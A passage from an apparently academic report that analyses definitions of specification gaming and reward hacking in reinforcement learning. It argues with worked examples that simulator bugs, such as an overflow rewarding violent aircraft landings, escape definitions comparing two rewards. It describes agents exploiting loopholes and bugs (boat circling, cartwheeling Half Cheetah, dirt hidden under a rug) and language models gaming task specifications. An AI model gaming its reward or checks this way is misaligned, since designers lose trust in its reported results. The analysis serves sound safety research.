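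An advantage of the broad view is that we can label a trick specification gaming before we know whether a bug caused it. In the same experiments, another policy lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life this way but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain an extra one, so it could repeat the cycle. On this account, the game worked properly and the scoring was too generous. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead blame a known bug that kept the game from counting the lost life. If the intended outcome was to get through the levels, the trick is specification gaming on either account.

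### When a loophole is a good sign

So far the intended outcome has been good play, but researchers who test learning algorithms often want something else. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that when Atari games are used as a benchmark, the aim is to test whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given, and it doesn't matter whether it uses a loophole. From this perspective, they even call specification gaming "a good sign", because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective.

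Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw their result this way. They list the discovery of bugs among their contributions, next to the comparison with a rival algorithm. MIT Technology Review, writing for a different purpose, described the same behaviour as cheating in the headline *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* (2018). Both reactions are reasonable. The algorithm found a high-scoring sequence of moves that Q\*bert's developers had never heard of, which is evidence that it searches well, and nobody was relying on it to play as the programmers had hoped.

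Even so, people who run benchmarks intend to learn which algorithm is better, and an exploit can interfere with that. The best policy that the simple algorithm found for Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, which is consistent with eight games near a million and 22 much lower ones. Two other training runs of the same algorithm averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, and the rival's best run averaged 12,775. Almost all of the about 20-fold difference between the two algorithms' best averages comes from a handful of games in which the bug happened to work. The researchers compared the algorithms with a statistical test based on the ranks of the scores, which, unlike a comparison of averages, limits the influence of a few enormous scores.

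The benchmark reading is therefore right about what the exploit reveals, but that does not make the exploit harmless for every benchmark. The reading also implies that the same run of a program can be specification gaming for someone who wants a competent player and a success for someone who wants a strong search algorithm. This follows from defining specification gaming by intentions, and the broad view can accept it.

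### What the breadth costs

A more serious problem is that the definition offers no way to recognise gaming when the intention is vague. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled that the move shocked Go players so much that some thought the operator had made a mistake. Feldt had a similar suspicion about the near-perfect landings. Move 37 turned out to be brilliant and the landings turned out to be the result of a bug, so surprise alone cannot distinguish gaming from a good solution.

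Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the specification. If the specification is right, an inventive agent produces a welcome solution, and if it is wrong, the agent may produce an unwelcome one, such as the flipped block. This explanation is plausible, but using it as a test is circular, because people usually discover that a specification was wrong by seeing a solution they dislike. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to distinguish the welcome ones from the rest, so it is unsurprising that the catalogues disagree over Thompson's circuit.

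Other researchers have not settled on the broad meaning either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, discusses specification gaming and reward hacking under one heading and defines reward hacking in terms of a loophole in the reward function. Yet it lists "simulator bug" as a separate failure with its own diagnostic question. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms, then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking and the exploitation of environmental bugs as another.

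The broad meaning is useful where there is no reward to examine. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term for language models that exploit flaws in a task's specification during deployment. The 2020 definition covers this use because it requires only a specification and an intended outcome.

But researchers who want measurements tend to use a narrower definition. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that most recorded cases were observed after the fact. To measure exactly how well a remedy works, it builds a small environment in which the gap between proxy reward and true reward is known in advance. It keeps the name "specification gaming" but adopts the comparison of two rewards from Skalse and colleagues. It describes gaming as the exploitation of a literal reward specification,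 which leaves the environment out of the definition.

"Literal specification" and "intended outcome" have no mathematical definition, so no theorem follows from them, and nobody can use them to check a new task before training starts. One could define them formally by writing down the intended decision problem, with its own reward and transition function, and asking whether it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the problem used in training. This would cover the boat, the landing and the walker, but designers would have to state both the reward they wanted and the world they had in mind. Skalse and colleagues avoid half of this requirement by holding the environment fixed, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids the other half by holding the reward fixed, and both prove theorems.

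## The view that hacking is a relation between two rewards

Skalse and colleagues formalize the intended outcome as a true reward and ask whether it ever ranks two policies in the opposite order from the proxy. One can then calculate whether a proxy can mislead, but the comparison can miss a bug in the shared environment because the bug affects both rewards alike.

### The definition

The definition applies to two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, relative to an environment and a set of policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of a policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

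J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable.

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, training that moves from π to π′ raises the proxy score while making the behaviour worse by the designers' own standard. Neither policy has to be optimal, and no training run has to reach them. Skalse and colleagues chose this demanding test because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

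Two rewards do not contradict each other if one ranks π above another policy and the second gives both policies the same value. This leaves two uninteresting ways for a pair of rewards to be unhackable. The rewards can be equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or one of them can be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A trivial reward never contradicts another reward, but it also provides no signal for training.

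The environment comes in before either reward does. In its most general form, a reward can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state s and the action a. Skalse and colleagues first fix the transition function T, and then average each reward over the possible next states:

R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over s′. Suppose the designers of the walking robot pay 4.5 for a running step that leaves the robot upright and nothing for one that ends in a fall. With a one in three chance of falling, the average is 3, the figure in the earlier example. In the faulty simulator, where the robot never falls, the same rule averages 4.5. The averaged reward therefore already contains some of the physics.

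The transition function also affects J₁ and J₂ through the visit counts, which are the same for both. If the physics code is wrong, the error affects both values, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The value of each is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

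| Proxy reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | True reward | Result | Choices that the rewards rank in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | None |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 | Unhackable | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 3 | Hackable | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the first two rows, the designers leave rooms out of the proxy. Omitting only the kitchen is safe under the definition, but omitting the bedroom as well is unsafe because the proxy then prefers a clean attic to a clean kitchen and bedroom. In the last two rows, the designers ignore differences between the rooms. This is safe unless the kitchen matters more than the other two rooms together. In that case, the proxy rates the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

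Under this definition, "unhackable" means only that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score. In the first row, a robot can still earn the full proxy reward and leave the kitchen dirty.

The example also includes almost no physics. A robot that chooses to clean a room always succeeds, so only the list of rewards can be wrong.

### Why most proxies are hackable

The main theorem concerns larger sets of policies. Roughly, a set of policies is open if one can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, in any environment, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on a policy set containing an open set must be equivalent. So if neither the proxy nor the true reward values all policies in such a set equally, and the two do not rank every pair of policies identically,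 they will rank some pair in opposite orders.

The reason is that value is linear in the visit counts. The walking robot shows how this works. Running leads to falls, and a fallen robot can't walk, so each visit to running displaces four visits to walking:

walking visits = 10 − 4 × running visits.

A walking step earns 1. If a running step earns ρ, the value of any policy is therefore

10 + (ρ − 4) × running visits.

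With the true reward of 3, more running is always worse. The same is true of any proxy reward below 4, so all such proxies are equivalent to the true reward. At exactly 4, every policy has the same value and the proxy is trivial. Above 4, more running is always better, and the proxy is hackable.

This robot is unusually forgiving because it has only one choice that matters, namely how much to run. Suppose it can also jog, which earns 2 per step and carries a one in ten chance of a fall. Each visit to jogging displaces 1.9 visits to walking. The true value of a policy becomes

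10 + 0.1 × jogging visits − 1 × running visits.

If the proxy gives 3.5 for running instead of 3, the last term shrinks to −0.5 × running visits and everything else stays the same. One visit to running now cancels the gain from five visits to jogging under the proxy, compared with ten under the true reward. A robot that runs once for every seven times it jogs falls between these two ratios. Its true value is 9.83, which is worse than the 10 it would get by always walking, but its proxy value is 10.12, which is better, so the two rewards are hackable.

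A policy's value under each reward is a linear function of its visit counts, so each reward has straight, parallel contour lines in the space of visit counts. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, some small step raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies leaves room for that step. No such step exists if both values increase in the same direction, but then the rewards agree about every pair of policies.

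Skalse and colleagues show that an unhackable proxy must still be trivial or equivalent if we consider only good policies, or only policies that rarely act at random, because both sets still contain an open set. On a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent, as with the cleaning robot and its eight policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem about finite sets the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a single line, a linear value can only rise, fall or stay level, which are the three cases of the robot that could only walk or run.

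The jogging example also shows how strict the definition is. Always jogging is the best policy under both rewards, with a value of 10.53, so training that found the best policy would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. They suggest ignoring disagreements below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. These changes would reduce false alarms, but simulator bugs cause the definition to miss cases of hacking.

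### A landing with an overflow

A simplified version of Feldt's aircraft simulator, with invented numbers, shows the problem. At the end of a landing, the state includes the stress on the aircraft, and the reward is minus that stress. This is exactly what the designers want, since their only aim is to keep the stress low. But the physics code stores only the remainder after dividing the stress by 65,536. The simulator therefore records a gentle landing's stress of 20,000 correctly, but records a violent landing's stress of 65,536 as 0.

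| Landing | Real stress | Stress in the simulator | Value in reality | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 20,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 | −20,000 |
| Violent | 65,536 | 0 | −65,536 | 0 |

Training in this simulator will favour the violent landing. To check for reward hacking, the designers compare the proxy reward with the true reward, both of which are minus the stress. In the simulator, violent braking always leads to a state with a stress of 0, so after the averaging step both rewards for violent braking are 0. The two rewards give every policy the same value, so they cannot rank any pair of policies in opposite order and are therefore unhackable.

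Applying the definition to the real world doesn't change the result, because two identical rewards are unhackable in every environment. Both rewards for violent braking would then be −65,536.

Skalse and colleagues describe unhackability as a guarantee that no hacking will occur. That is correct in their sense, since the proxy does not depart from the true reward. But a designer who took the guarantee as permission to train in this simulator and use the result would wreck an aircraft. It would be better if the definition did not apply to this case, because the designer would then look for another test instead of wrongly concluding that the result was safe to use.

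The table does contain a reversal. The violent landing scores 20,000 higher in the simulator, and the gentle one scores 45,536 higher in reality. Finding this reversal requires comparing two environments under one reward, whereas the definition compares two rewards in one environment. The designers could also produce a reversal by writing a true reward that penalises violent braking directly, but they would first have to know about or suspect the overflow.

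Practical checklists can avoid this mistake by including a separate check for simulator bugs. The check in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour. A script that brakes as hard as possible would score a perfect 0, and an engineer would see at once that something was wrong.

### Other comparisons of two rewards

The earlier definition may wrongly rule out hacking only because it is so strict. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a less strict one in *Correlated Proxies*. They object that almost no practical proxy could be unhackable under the earlier definition. They also want to exclude rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy. For example, training on the negative of the true reward makes the true reward fall, but they would not call that hacking, because such a reward was never a reasonable proxy.

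Their definition uses a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. It has two steps:

- A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

In one of their experiments, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the true reward is minus the total commute time. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when cars behave like ordinary human drivers. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. This is a convincing case of hacking, and the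 definition covers it without classing every slightly imperfect proxy as hackable.

However, this definition does no better on the landing. Suppose half the base policy's landings have a stress of 20,000 and half 30,000, for an average value of −25,000. The proxy and the true reward are identical, so their correlation is 1. The optimised policy brakes violently and has a true value of 0 in the simulator. This is higher than −25,000, so by this definition no hacking has occurred.

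Measuring the final true value on a real aircraft would be a small change that fixes this. The designers would get −65,536, far below the base policy's value. But Laidlaw and colleagues' definition has a single transition function, and their traffic experiment computed both rewards in the same simulator. If the simulator modeled traffic incorrectly, both rewards would be wrong.

An older framework comes closer to the subject of bugs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers a fault in its own reward sensor. Standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor or causes a buffer overflow, and the robot then observes the maximum reward. They model such cases by adding a corruption function C to an MDP. In each state s, it turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes:

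observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

In most states, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it makes the observed reward 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is. In the boat race, C likewise raises the observed reward in the lagoon where the boat circled.

Everitt and colleagues use this framework to prove that an agent cannot solve the problem without some assumption about the corruption. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. For any problem with true reward r, there is another with true reward 1 − r in which a different corruption produces the same observations. An agent can't tell the two problems apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards add up to 1 per step.

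The overflow in the landing resembles the one in the shower, but it happens in a different place. When the simulated aircraft stops after violent braking, the state records a stress of 0. The true and observed rewards for that state are both 0, so there is no corruption. If the physics code instead computed a stress of 65,536 correctly, and the number rolled over only when a later line of code turned it into a reward, the true reward would be −65,536 and the observed reward would be 0. The landing would then be a clear case of corruption, although the trained policy and the damage to a real aircraft would be the same in both versions.

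Everitt and colleagues allow for an agent that does not know which transition function it faces. But each problem the agent might face has only one transition function, which governs both the true and observed rewards.

More recently, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defined reward hacking as occurring when the proxy reward for a single action in a single state is far greater than the true reward. In the landing example, the two rewards are equal everywhere. Singha leaves uncertainty about transitions to a separate field, robust reinforcement learning, and uses the paper's method to handle uncertainty about rewards.

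Another weakness of this definition is that a proxy can overestimate the true reward everywhere and still rank every policy correctly. In a task that never ends, for example, adding 1,000 to the reward for every action raises every policy's return by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues would call such a proxy equivalent to the true reward, which seems right.

The four definitions differ on how bad a proxy has to be, but none of them counts the landing as reward hacking, because each compares two rewards and the landing involves only one.

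A definition can avoid this by judging the outcome in the true environment. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) allow that designers may be uncertain about the true transition function as well as the true reward. They compare an agent's performance with the value if nobody deploys an agent, and with the usually far lower value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the first value but stays far above the second, so it has done harm without causing a catastrophe.

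On this approach, the real stress would count against the landing software, whatever the simulator recorded. But Marklund and colleagues aim to measure how bad an outcome is, so their definition would include the damage without showing whether the fault was in the reward or in the simulated physics.

### The radio and the cartwheel

Skalse and colleagues mention two of the catalogued cases that seem to involve the environment. Their paper opens with a list of unintended outcomes that includes the evolved radio, and later cites a simulated runner that moved so fast it broke its simulator.

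Their definition can cover the radio. The proxy reward was the fitness function, and the true reward would presumably be given only for a signal that the circuit produced by itself. A circuit that oscillates on its own but slightly off the target frequency would score lower than the radio on the proxy but higher on the true reward, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. Describing the failure this way doesn't require a second environment, but the state has to include where the signal came from, since otherwise no reward could distinguish the two circuits.

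The runner is Half Cheetah, the two-legged figure in MuJoCo whose entry in Krakovna's list left it unclear whether an overflow caused the behaviour or resulted from it. The original work, *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), is about tuning an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. Such algorithms have dozens of settings, including how far ahead to plan. The researchers let a computer search for good settings and compared the results with settings a human expert had chosen.

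The task was to run to the right as fast as possible. Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel repeatedly instead, and moved much faster than a running gait allows. The best returns were about ten times those from the expert's settings. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that the simulator failed with an overflow error. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues' own summary of the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021), quotes the MuJoCo log warning of a huge or undefined acceleration and an unstable simulation.

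So the speed came before the overflow, which ended the run. In the landing case, by contrast, the overflow itself produced the high score.

Skalse and colleagues consider all policies instead of only the best, partly because behaviour can change suddenly when optimisation improves. They cite the cartwheels as an example, and the experiment supports them. One of the tuning methods returned agents to an earlier version after a sharp drop in performance. It reliably produced fast running but prevented cartwheels, because an agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to roll. A designer who had used only that method would have had little reason to expect a much faster gait.

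Whether the cartwheels were also reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. Lambert and colleagues call them "exploitative" and note that the figure is supposed to run. If the true reward is given only for running, a slow run scores higher than a fast cartwheel on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the two rewards are hackable. If the designers wanted speed by any means, the proxy and the true reward are the same, and the agent's high score was not reward hacking.

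The last stage is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues write that their algorithm discovered a bug that lets the forward speed grow to infinity. A reward for speed is still the right reward here, but no physical body could reach the simulated speed. If the errors added speed before the run failed, that part of the score came from the physics code, and comparing rewards would not reveal it, just as it does not reveal the overflow in the landing. Rerunning the cartwheels with a shorter time step would help show how much of the speed depended on such errors.

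The name "Half Cheetah" therefore refers to both a gait, which the definition can handle if the designers objected to it, and a numerical failure, which the definition can't handle.

### Why hold the environment fixed?

One good reason for the restriction is that it changes only one thing at a time. A fault in either the reward or the physics could teach the walking robot the same bad policy. If a definition let both vary, it would be unclear which had caused a reversed ranking. In a fixed environment, any reversal must come from the rewards.

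The theorem also depends on this restriction, because value is linear in the visit counts only while those counts belong to one environment. Theorem 1 makes no assumptions about the transition function, so it holds whether the simulator is accurate or broken. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* confirms that the proof does not carry over to faulty physics, because value is not linear in the transition probabilities.

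Small experiments benefit too. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot can take dirt to a bin, which is what the designers want, or hide it under a rug, which fools a cheap sensor. A piece of dirt can leave the sensor's view in three ways: the robot delivers it, covers it, or picks it up and is still carrying it when time runs out. It follows that

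gain in proxy reward = pieces delivered + pieces covered or still carried.

An agent trained only on the proxy earned a proxy reward of 2 by covering two pieces of dirt and delivering none. The gap between the proxy and the true reward is exactly the number of pieces covered, so it doesn't have to be estimated. However, the proof relies on listing every way that dirt can disappear, and a bug that deleted dirt from the grid would add another.

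Skalse and colleagues set out to study proxies and did not promise to classify every case in the catalogues. Their definition specifies the rewards, policies and environment it applies to. Under those conditions, "unhackable" means that the proxy cannot mislead anyone about the true reward in that environment. This statement is true in the landing example, but the designers need a different one.

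But the paper's framing is wider than its definition. Its motivating question is "When is it safe to optimise a proxy?", and in the landing example optimising a perfect proxy is unsafe. Dharna and colleagues cite the paper when they describe reward hacking more broadly, as any effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and they include glitches in the environment. Some of those glitches are not hacking under the paper's definition.

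The paper's practical advice covers more cases than its formal result. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. For the landing software, that check would need a real aircraft or an independently written simulator, because a second test in the same simulator would reproduce the overflow and the perfect score.

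## The view that the true reward can absorb the fault

In the landing example, the true reward and the proxy were both minus the stress. A defender of the definition can object that the designers never wanted an aircraft to brake hard enough to wreck itself, and would have rejected the simulated landing if they had understood it. If the true reward expresses what they want, it should score violent braking low inside the simulator too, whatever stress the physics code records. The true reward then differs from the proxy, and comparing the two exposes the fault.

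### Scoring the glitch itself

If the true reward gives each landing its real value, even inside the simulator, it ranks the gentle landing above the violent one. The proxy still ranks them the other way, so the rewards are hackable under the existing definition, without a second environment.

Skalse and colleagues support this view in a remark about reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor. Some researchers separate tampering from other ways of getting an undeserved reward. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, as long as the effects of tampering show up in the state.

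The same seems to hold for bugs. A reward can penalise an agent for using a bug if the state or the action shows that it did. In the landing, the violent braking is an action, so a reward can penalise it even though the recorded stress is 0. If the state lacks the information, designers can often add it, for instance with a flag that records when two solid bodies overlap.

The definition is hard to use as a test before training because you have to know about the overflow first, but that doesn't make it wrong. The boat's designers had no reward that captured finishing the race either, and people still call the boat's behaviour reward hacking. On this view, the true reward covers what designers would want in cases they have not imagined.

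Some researchers already talk this way. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for solar structures in which the first runs earned extremely high scores by violating the laws of physics. Some designs had disconnected tiers floating in the air, and others exploited the coarse steps of the optics simulator. After each round, a human expert and a coding agent looked for violations, then changed the scoring function or the simulator to rule them out. The researchers call the problem reward hacking in either case.

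### A reward for every exploit

Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* seems to go further. The paper defines model exploitation as a case where two transition functions rank two policies in opposite orders under the same reward. The proposition states that for every such case there is a second reward that forms a hackable pair with the original in just one of the two environments.

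The proof can be set in either environment because the definition is symmetric, but the absorption view requires the simulator. Suppose that under the reward R, policy π has a higher value than π′ in the simulator and a lower value in reality.

1. Let F and F′ be the visit counts of π and π′ in the simulator. The two policies have different values there, so F and F′ must differ somewhere.
2. Define a new reward R′ = F′ − F. It is positive for whatever π′ does more often than π, and negative for whatever π′ does less often.
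3. Value is the sum of rewards times visit counts. Under R′, the value of π′ therefore exceeds the value of π by

Σ R′(s, a) × (F′(s, a) − F(s, a)) = Σ (F′(s, a) − F(s, a))².

This is a sum of squares that are not all zero, so it is positive. R′ therefore ranks π′ above π, while R ranks π above π′, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

The theorem is correct, but it supports the absorption view less than it seems to. The proof uses reality only to pick the pair of policies. After that, the new reward depends only on what those two policies do in the simulator. The same method would reverse the ranking of any two policies with different visit counts, including two that the simulator ranks correctly. The proof doesn't ensure that the designers would agree with R′ about any other policy.

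### A bug that no reward can undo

The landing example has only two policies, so reversing their order settles the whole comparison. A slightly larger example, invented and calculated for this report, shows what can go wrong with four policies.

A robot starts in state s1 or s2 with equal chance and has two actions, a and b. It can end up in M (modest), which gives a reward of 1, W (win), which gives 2, or D (dead end), which gives 0. The robot receives the reward once, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

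| State | Action | Next state in reality | Next state in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | D | D |
| s1 | b | W | W |
| s2 | a | M | M |
| s2 | b | s1 | W |

The simulator's only fault is in the last row. In reality, action b takes the robot from s2 to s1, where it has to choose again, but the simulator moves it straight to the win.

The name of each policy below gives its action at s1, followed by its action at s2.

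| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ab | 0 | 0.90 |
| ba | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| bb | 1.71 | 1.80 |

Under the policy ab, a robot that starts at s1 goes to the dead end. If it starts at s2, in reality it moves to s1 and then to the dead end, so it earns nothing. In the simulator it reaches W after one step and earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which adds 0.90 to the policy's average return because half of the runs start at s2. So ab scores higher than aa in the simulator but lower in reality.

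The designers would like a true reward that ranks these policies inside the simulator as reality does. No such reward exists. Every simulated run visits either s1 or s2, but never both. Under any reward, a policy's simulated value is therefore half of what it earns from s1 plus half of what it earns from s2, and the choice at one state has no effect on the earnings from the other. It follows that

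J(aa) + J(bb) = J(ab) + J(ba),

because both sides add up the same four halves. With the original reward, each side is 2.25. In reality, however, aa is better than ab, and bb is better than ba. A reward that matched this ranking would make the left side larger than the right, which is impossible.

Action b at s2 has no single real worth, because it is worth 1.62 if the robot would then choose b at s1 and 0 if it would choose a. The simulated run ends before the robot reaches s1, so any reward must be the same in both cases.

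This is related to a known limit on rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable reward even when the environment is correct. In one of their examples, an agent with two actions should take a different one in each of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Skalse and colleagues found that, in a problem with two states and two actions, rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies. In the simulator with s1 and s2, rewards can produce 8.

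Memory can sometimes remove the limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar task that an ordinary reward cannot express but a reward machine can, because a reward machine lets the reward depend on what happened earlier in the run. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points to the related remedy of constructing a richer set of states. Neither helps here, because a record of the run contains nothing about a state that the run never visited. Adding s1 to the run would mean repairing the transition function.

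A reward that remembers past steps does help with the walking robot whose simulator left out falls. The real robot stays upright on each running step with probability 2/3. The designers could keep the faulty simulator and multiply every reward by 2/3 for each running step the robot has already taken. Every policy would then get its real value, including 7.5 for always running. But the designers can choose the factor 2/3 only if they know how often the real robot falls, and then they could add the falls to the simulator instead.

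Even this remedy works only if a fallen robot has no choices left to make. If a real robot could get up again by choosing the right action, it could not learn to do so in the simulator, because it would never be on the floor there. More generally, as Abel and colleagues point out, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

### What a penalty costs

The designers might settle for a simpler fix and penalise the glitch. Suppose they subtract a penalty p whenever the robot takes action b at s2. Half of the runs start at s2, so the simulated values of ab and bb both fall by p/2. The penalty must exceed 0.9 to push ab below aa, but any such penalty also pushes bb below ba. With a penalty of 1, the simulated values are 0.45 for aa, 0.40 for ab, 1.35 for ba and 1.30 for bb. Training now favours ba, which is worth 1.35 in reality, about a fifth less than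 bb.

Without the penalty, training that found the best simulated policy would have found bb, which is also the best real policy. The bug does reverse the ranking of aa and ab, so a search that moved from aa to ab would make the robot perform worse. But a reversed pair does not guarantee harm, and here the penalty does more harm than the bug would have done if the search were thorough. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly note that a simulator need not reproduce real physics exactly, since a policy can still transfer if it is robust to the differences.

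The reward from Proposition 3 does worse than the penalty. For ab and aa, it assigns +0.5 to action a at s2, −0.5 to action b at s2, +0.45 to reaching M and −0.45 to reaching W. This reward ranks aa above ab, as the theorem guarantees, but it also penalises the robot for reaching W legitimately from s1, although the designers wanted it to win. The best policy under this reward is aa, which has a real value of only 0.45, and the worst is bb.

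Another construction does make bb the best policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal under a reward that gives 0 to the actions it sometimes takes and −1 to all others. For bb, this means −1 for action a at either state. However, the designers would have to know which policy they wanted before they could write the reward. The reward would also still rank aa below ab, when aa should rank higher.

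In practice, some penalties have reduced performance little or not at all. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), the simulator let a driving policy switch the steering instantly from one limit to the other without penalty, which made the physical car slalom. The researchers penalised only that switch, instead of all fast steering, and report that the slalom disappeared while the car still cornered optimally. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule. Steering angles run from −1 to 1, and the policy loses 2 points when the product of the previous and current angles is −1, which happens only if the steering goes from one extreme to the other in a single step.

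*Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot hand. The simulator's soft-body physics allowed the hand to force its fingertips inside the piano. A penalty for such collisions sped up learning at first but did not change the final strategy. After about two million episodes, the versions trained with and without the penalty played equally well, as measured by a score that balances missed notes against wrong ones.

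These penalties do little harm because no good real policy needs the behaviour they discourage. A car's wheels can't jump from one limit to the other in an instant, and a finger can't pass into a solid key. But in the example with s1 and s2, action b at s2 is good in reality and has the wrong result in the simulator. The robot can't take it in the simulator without triggering the glitch, so any penalty for triggering the glitch also penalises the good action.

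### Learning the correction from real data

Designers don't have to set the penalties by hand. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of absorption into a training method called DARC. The agent trains in the simulator, but for each transition it receives the usual reward plus a correction:

correction = log(probability of the transition in reality) − log(its probability in the simulator).

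The correction is zero where the simulator is right, and negative where the simulator makes a transition too likely. The designers can estimate it without knowing the real probabilities. They collect a modest number of real transitions and train two classifiers to distinguish them from simulated ones. One classifier takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. Comparing their outputs gives the estimate.

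In a simple grid test, the real version had an obstacle on the direct route to the goal, but the simulator did not. Ordinary training produced a policy that took the direct route and would have failed in the real version. With the correction, the policy went around the obstacle. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried four tasks with simulated robots, using a second simulation in place of reality. On three of them, the method matched or beat training directly in the second simulation, with five to ten times less experience from it.

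This is good evidence that a reward can make up for wrong physics without anyone listing the glitches. But the method assumes that every transition possible in reality is also possible in the simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that otherwise the best real policy might involve behaviour the simulator doesn't allow. The s1 and s2 example violates this assumption, because the real move from s2 to s1 never occurs in simulation. The jump from s2 to W has a real probability of zero, so its correction is minus infinity. That rules out action b at s2 and leaves ba as the best policy, just as the large penalty did. One of the four robot tasks also partly violated the assumption, but the method still worked.

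The method's performance guarantee also requires the best real policy to earn about as much reward in the simulator as in reality. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, tested cases in which this requirement is likely to fail. In one set of tests, they disabled a joint of the robot in the simulator but not in the target environment, which was again a simulation. In another, they made gravity in the target environment 1.5 times as strong. They trained policies with DARC and measured the ordinary reward in both environments.

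| Robot | Difference between the environments | DARC policy in the simulator | Same policy in the target | Best policy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Joint disabled in the simulator | 6,995 | 4,133 | 8,543 |
| Walker2d | Stronger gravity in the target | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 |

The Walker2d policy lost almost all of its reward. Guo and colleagues explain that the correction makes the agent's simulated runs resemble good runs in the target environment, but the same actions need not produce those runs once the physics changes. Since changing the reward in the simulator was not enough in these tests, they added a second stage, in which another policy learns to reproduce the sequence of states instead of the actions. This raised the scores in the target to 7,067 for HalfCheetah and 4,409 for Walker2d.

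All these corrections also rely on information from outside the simulator. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), most methods that correct for or tolerate mismatched physics need either interactive access to the target environment or an assumption about the size of the mismatch. The absorption view's formal definition uses only one environment, but when the simulator represents a real machine, designers must consult a second environment to specify the true reward.

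### When the simulator is the intended world

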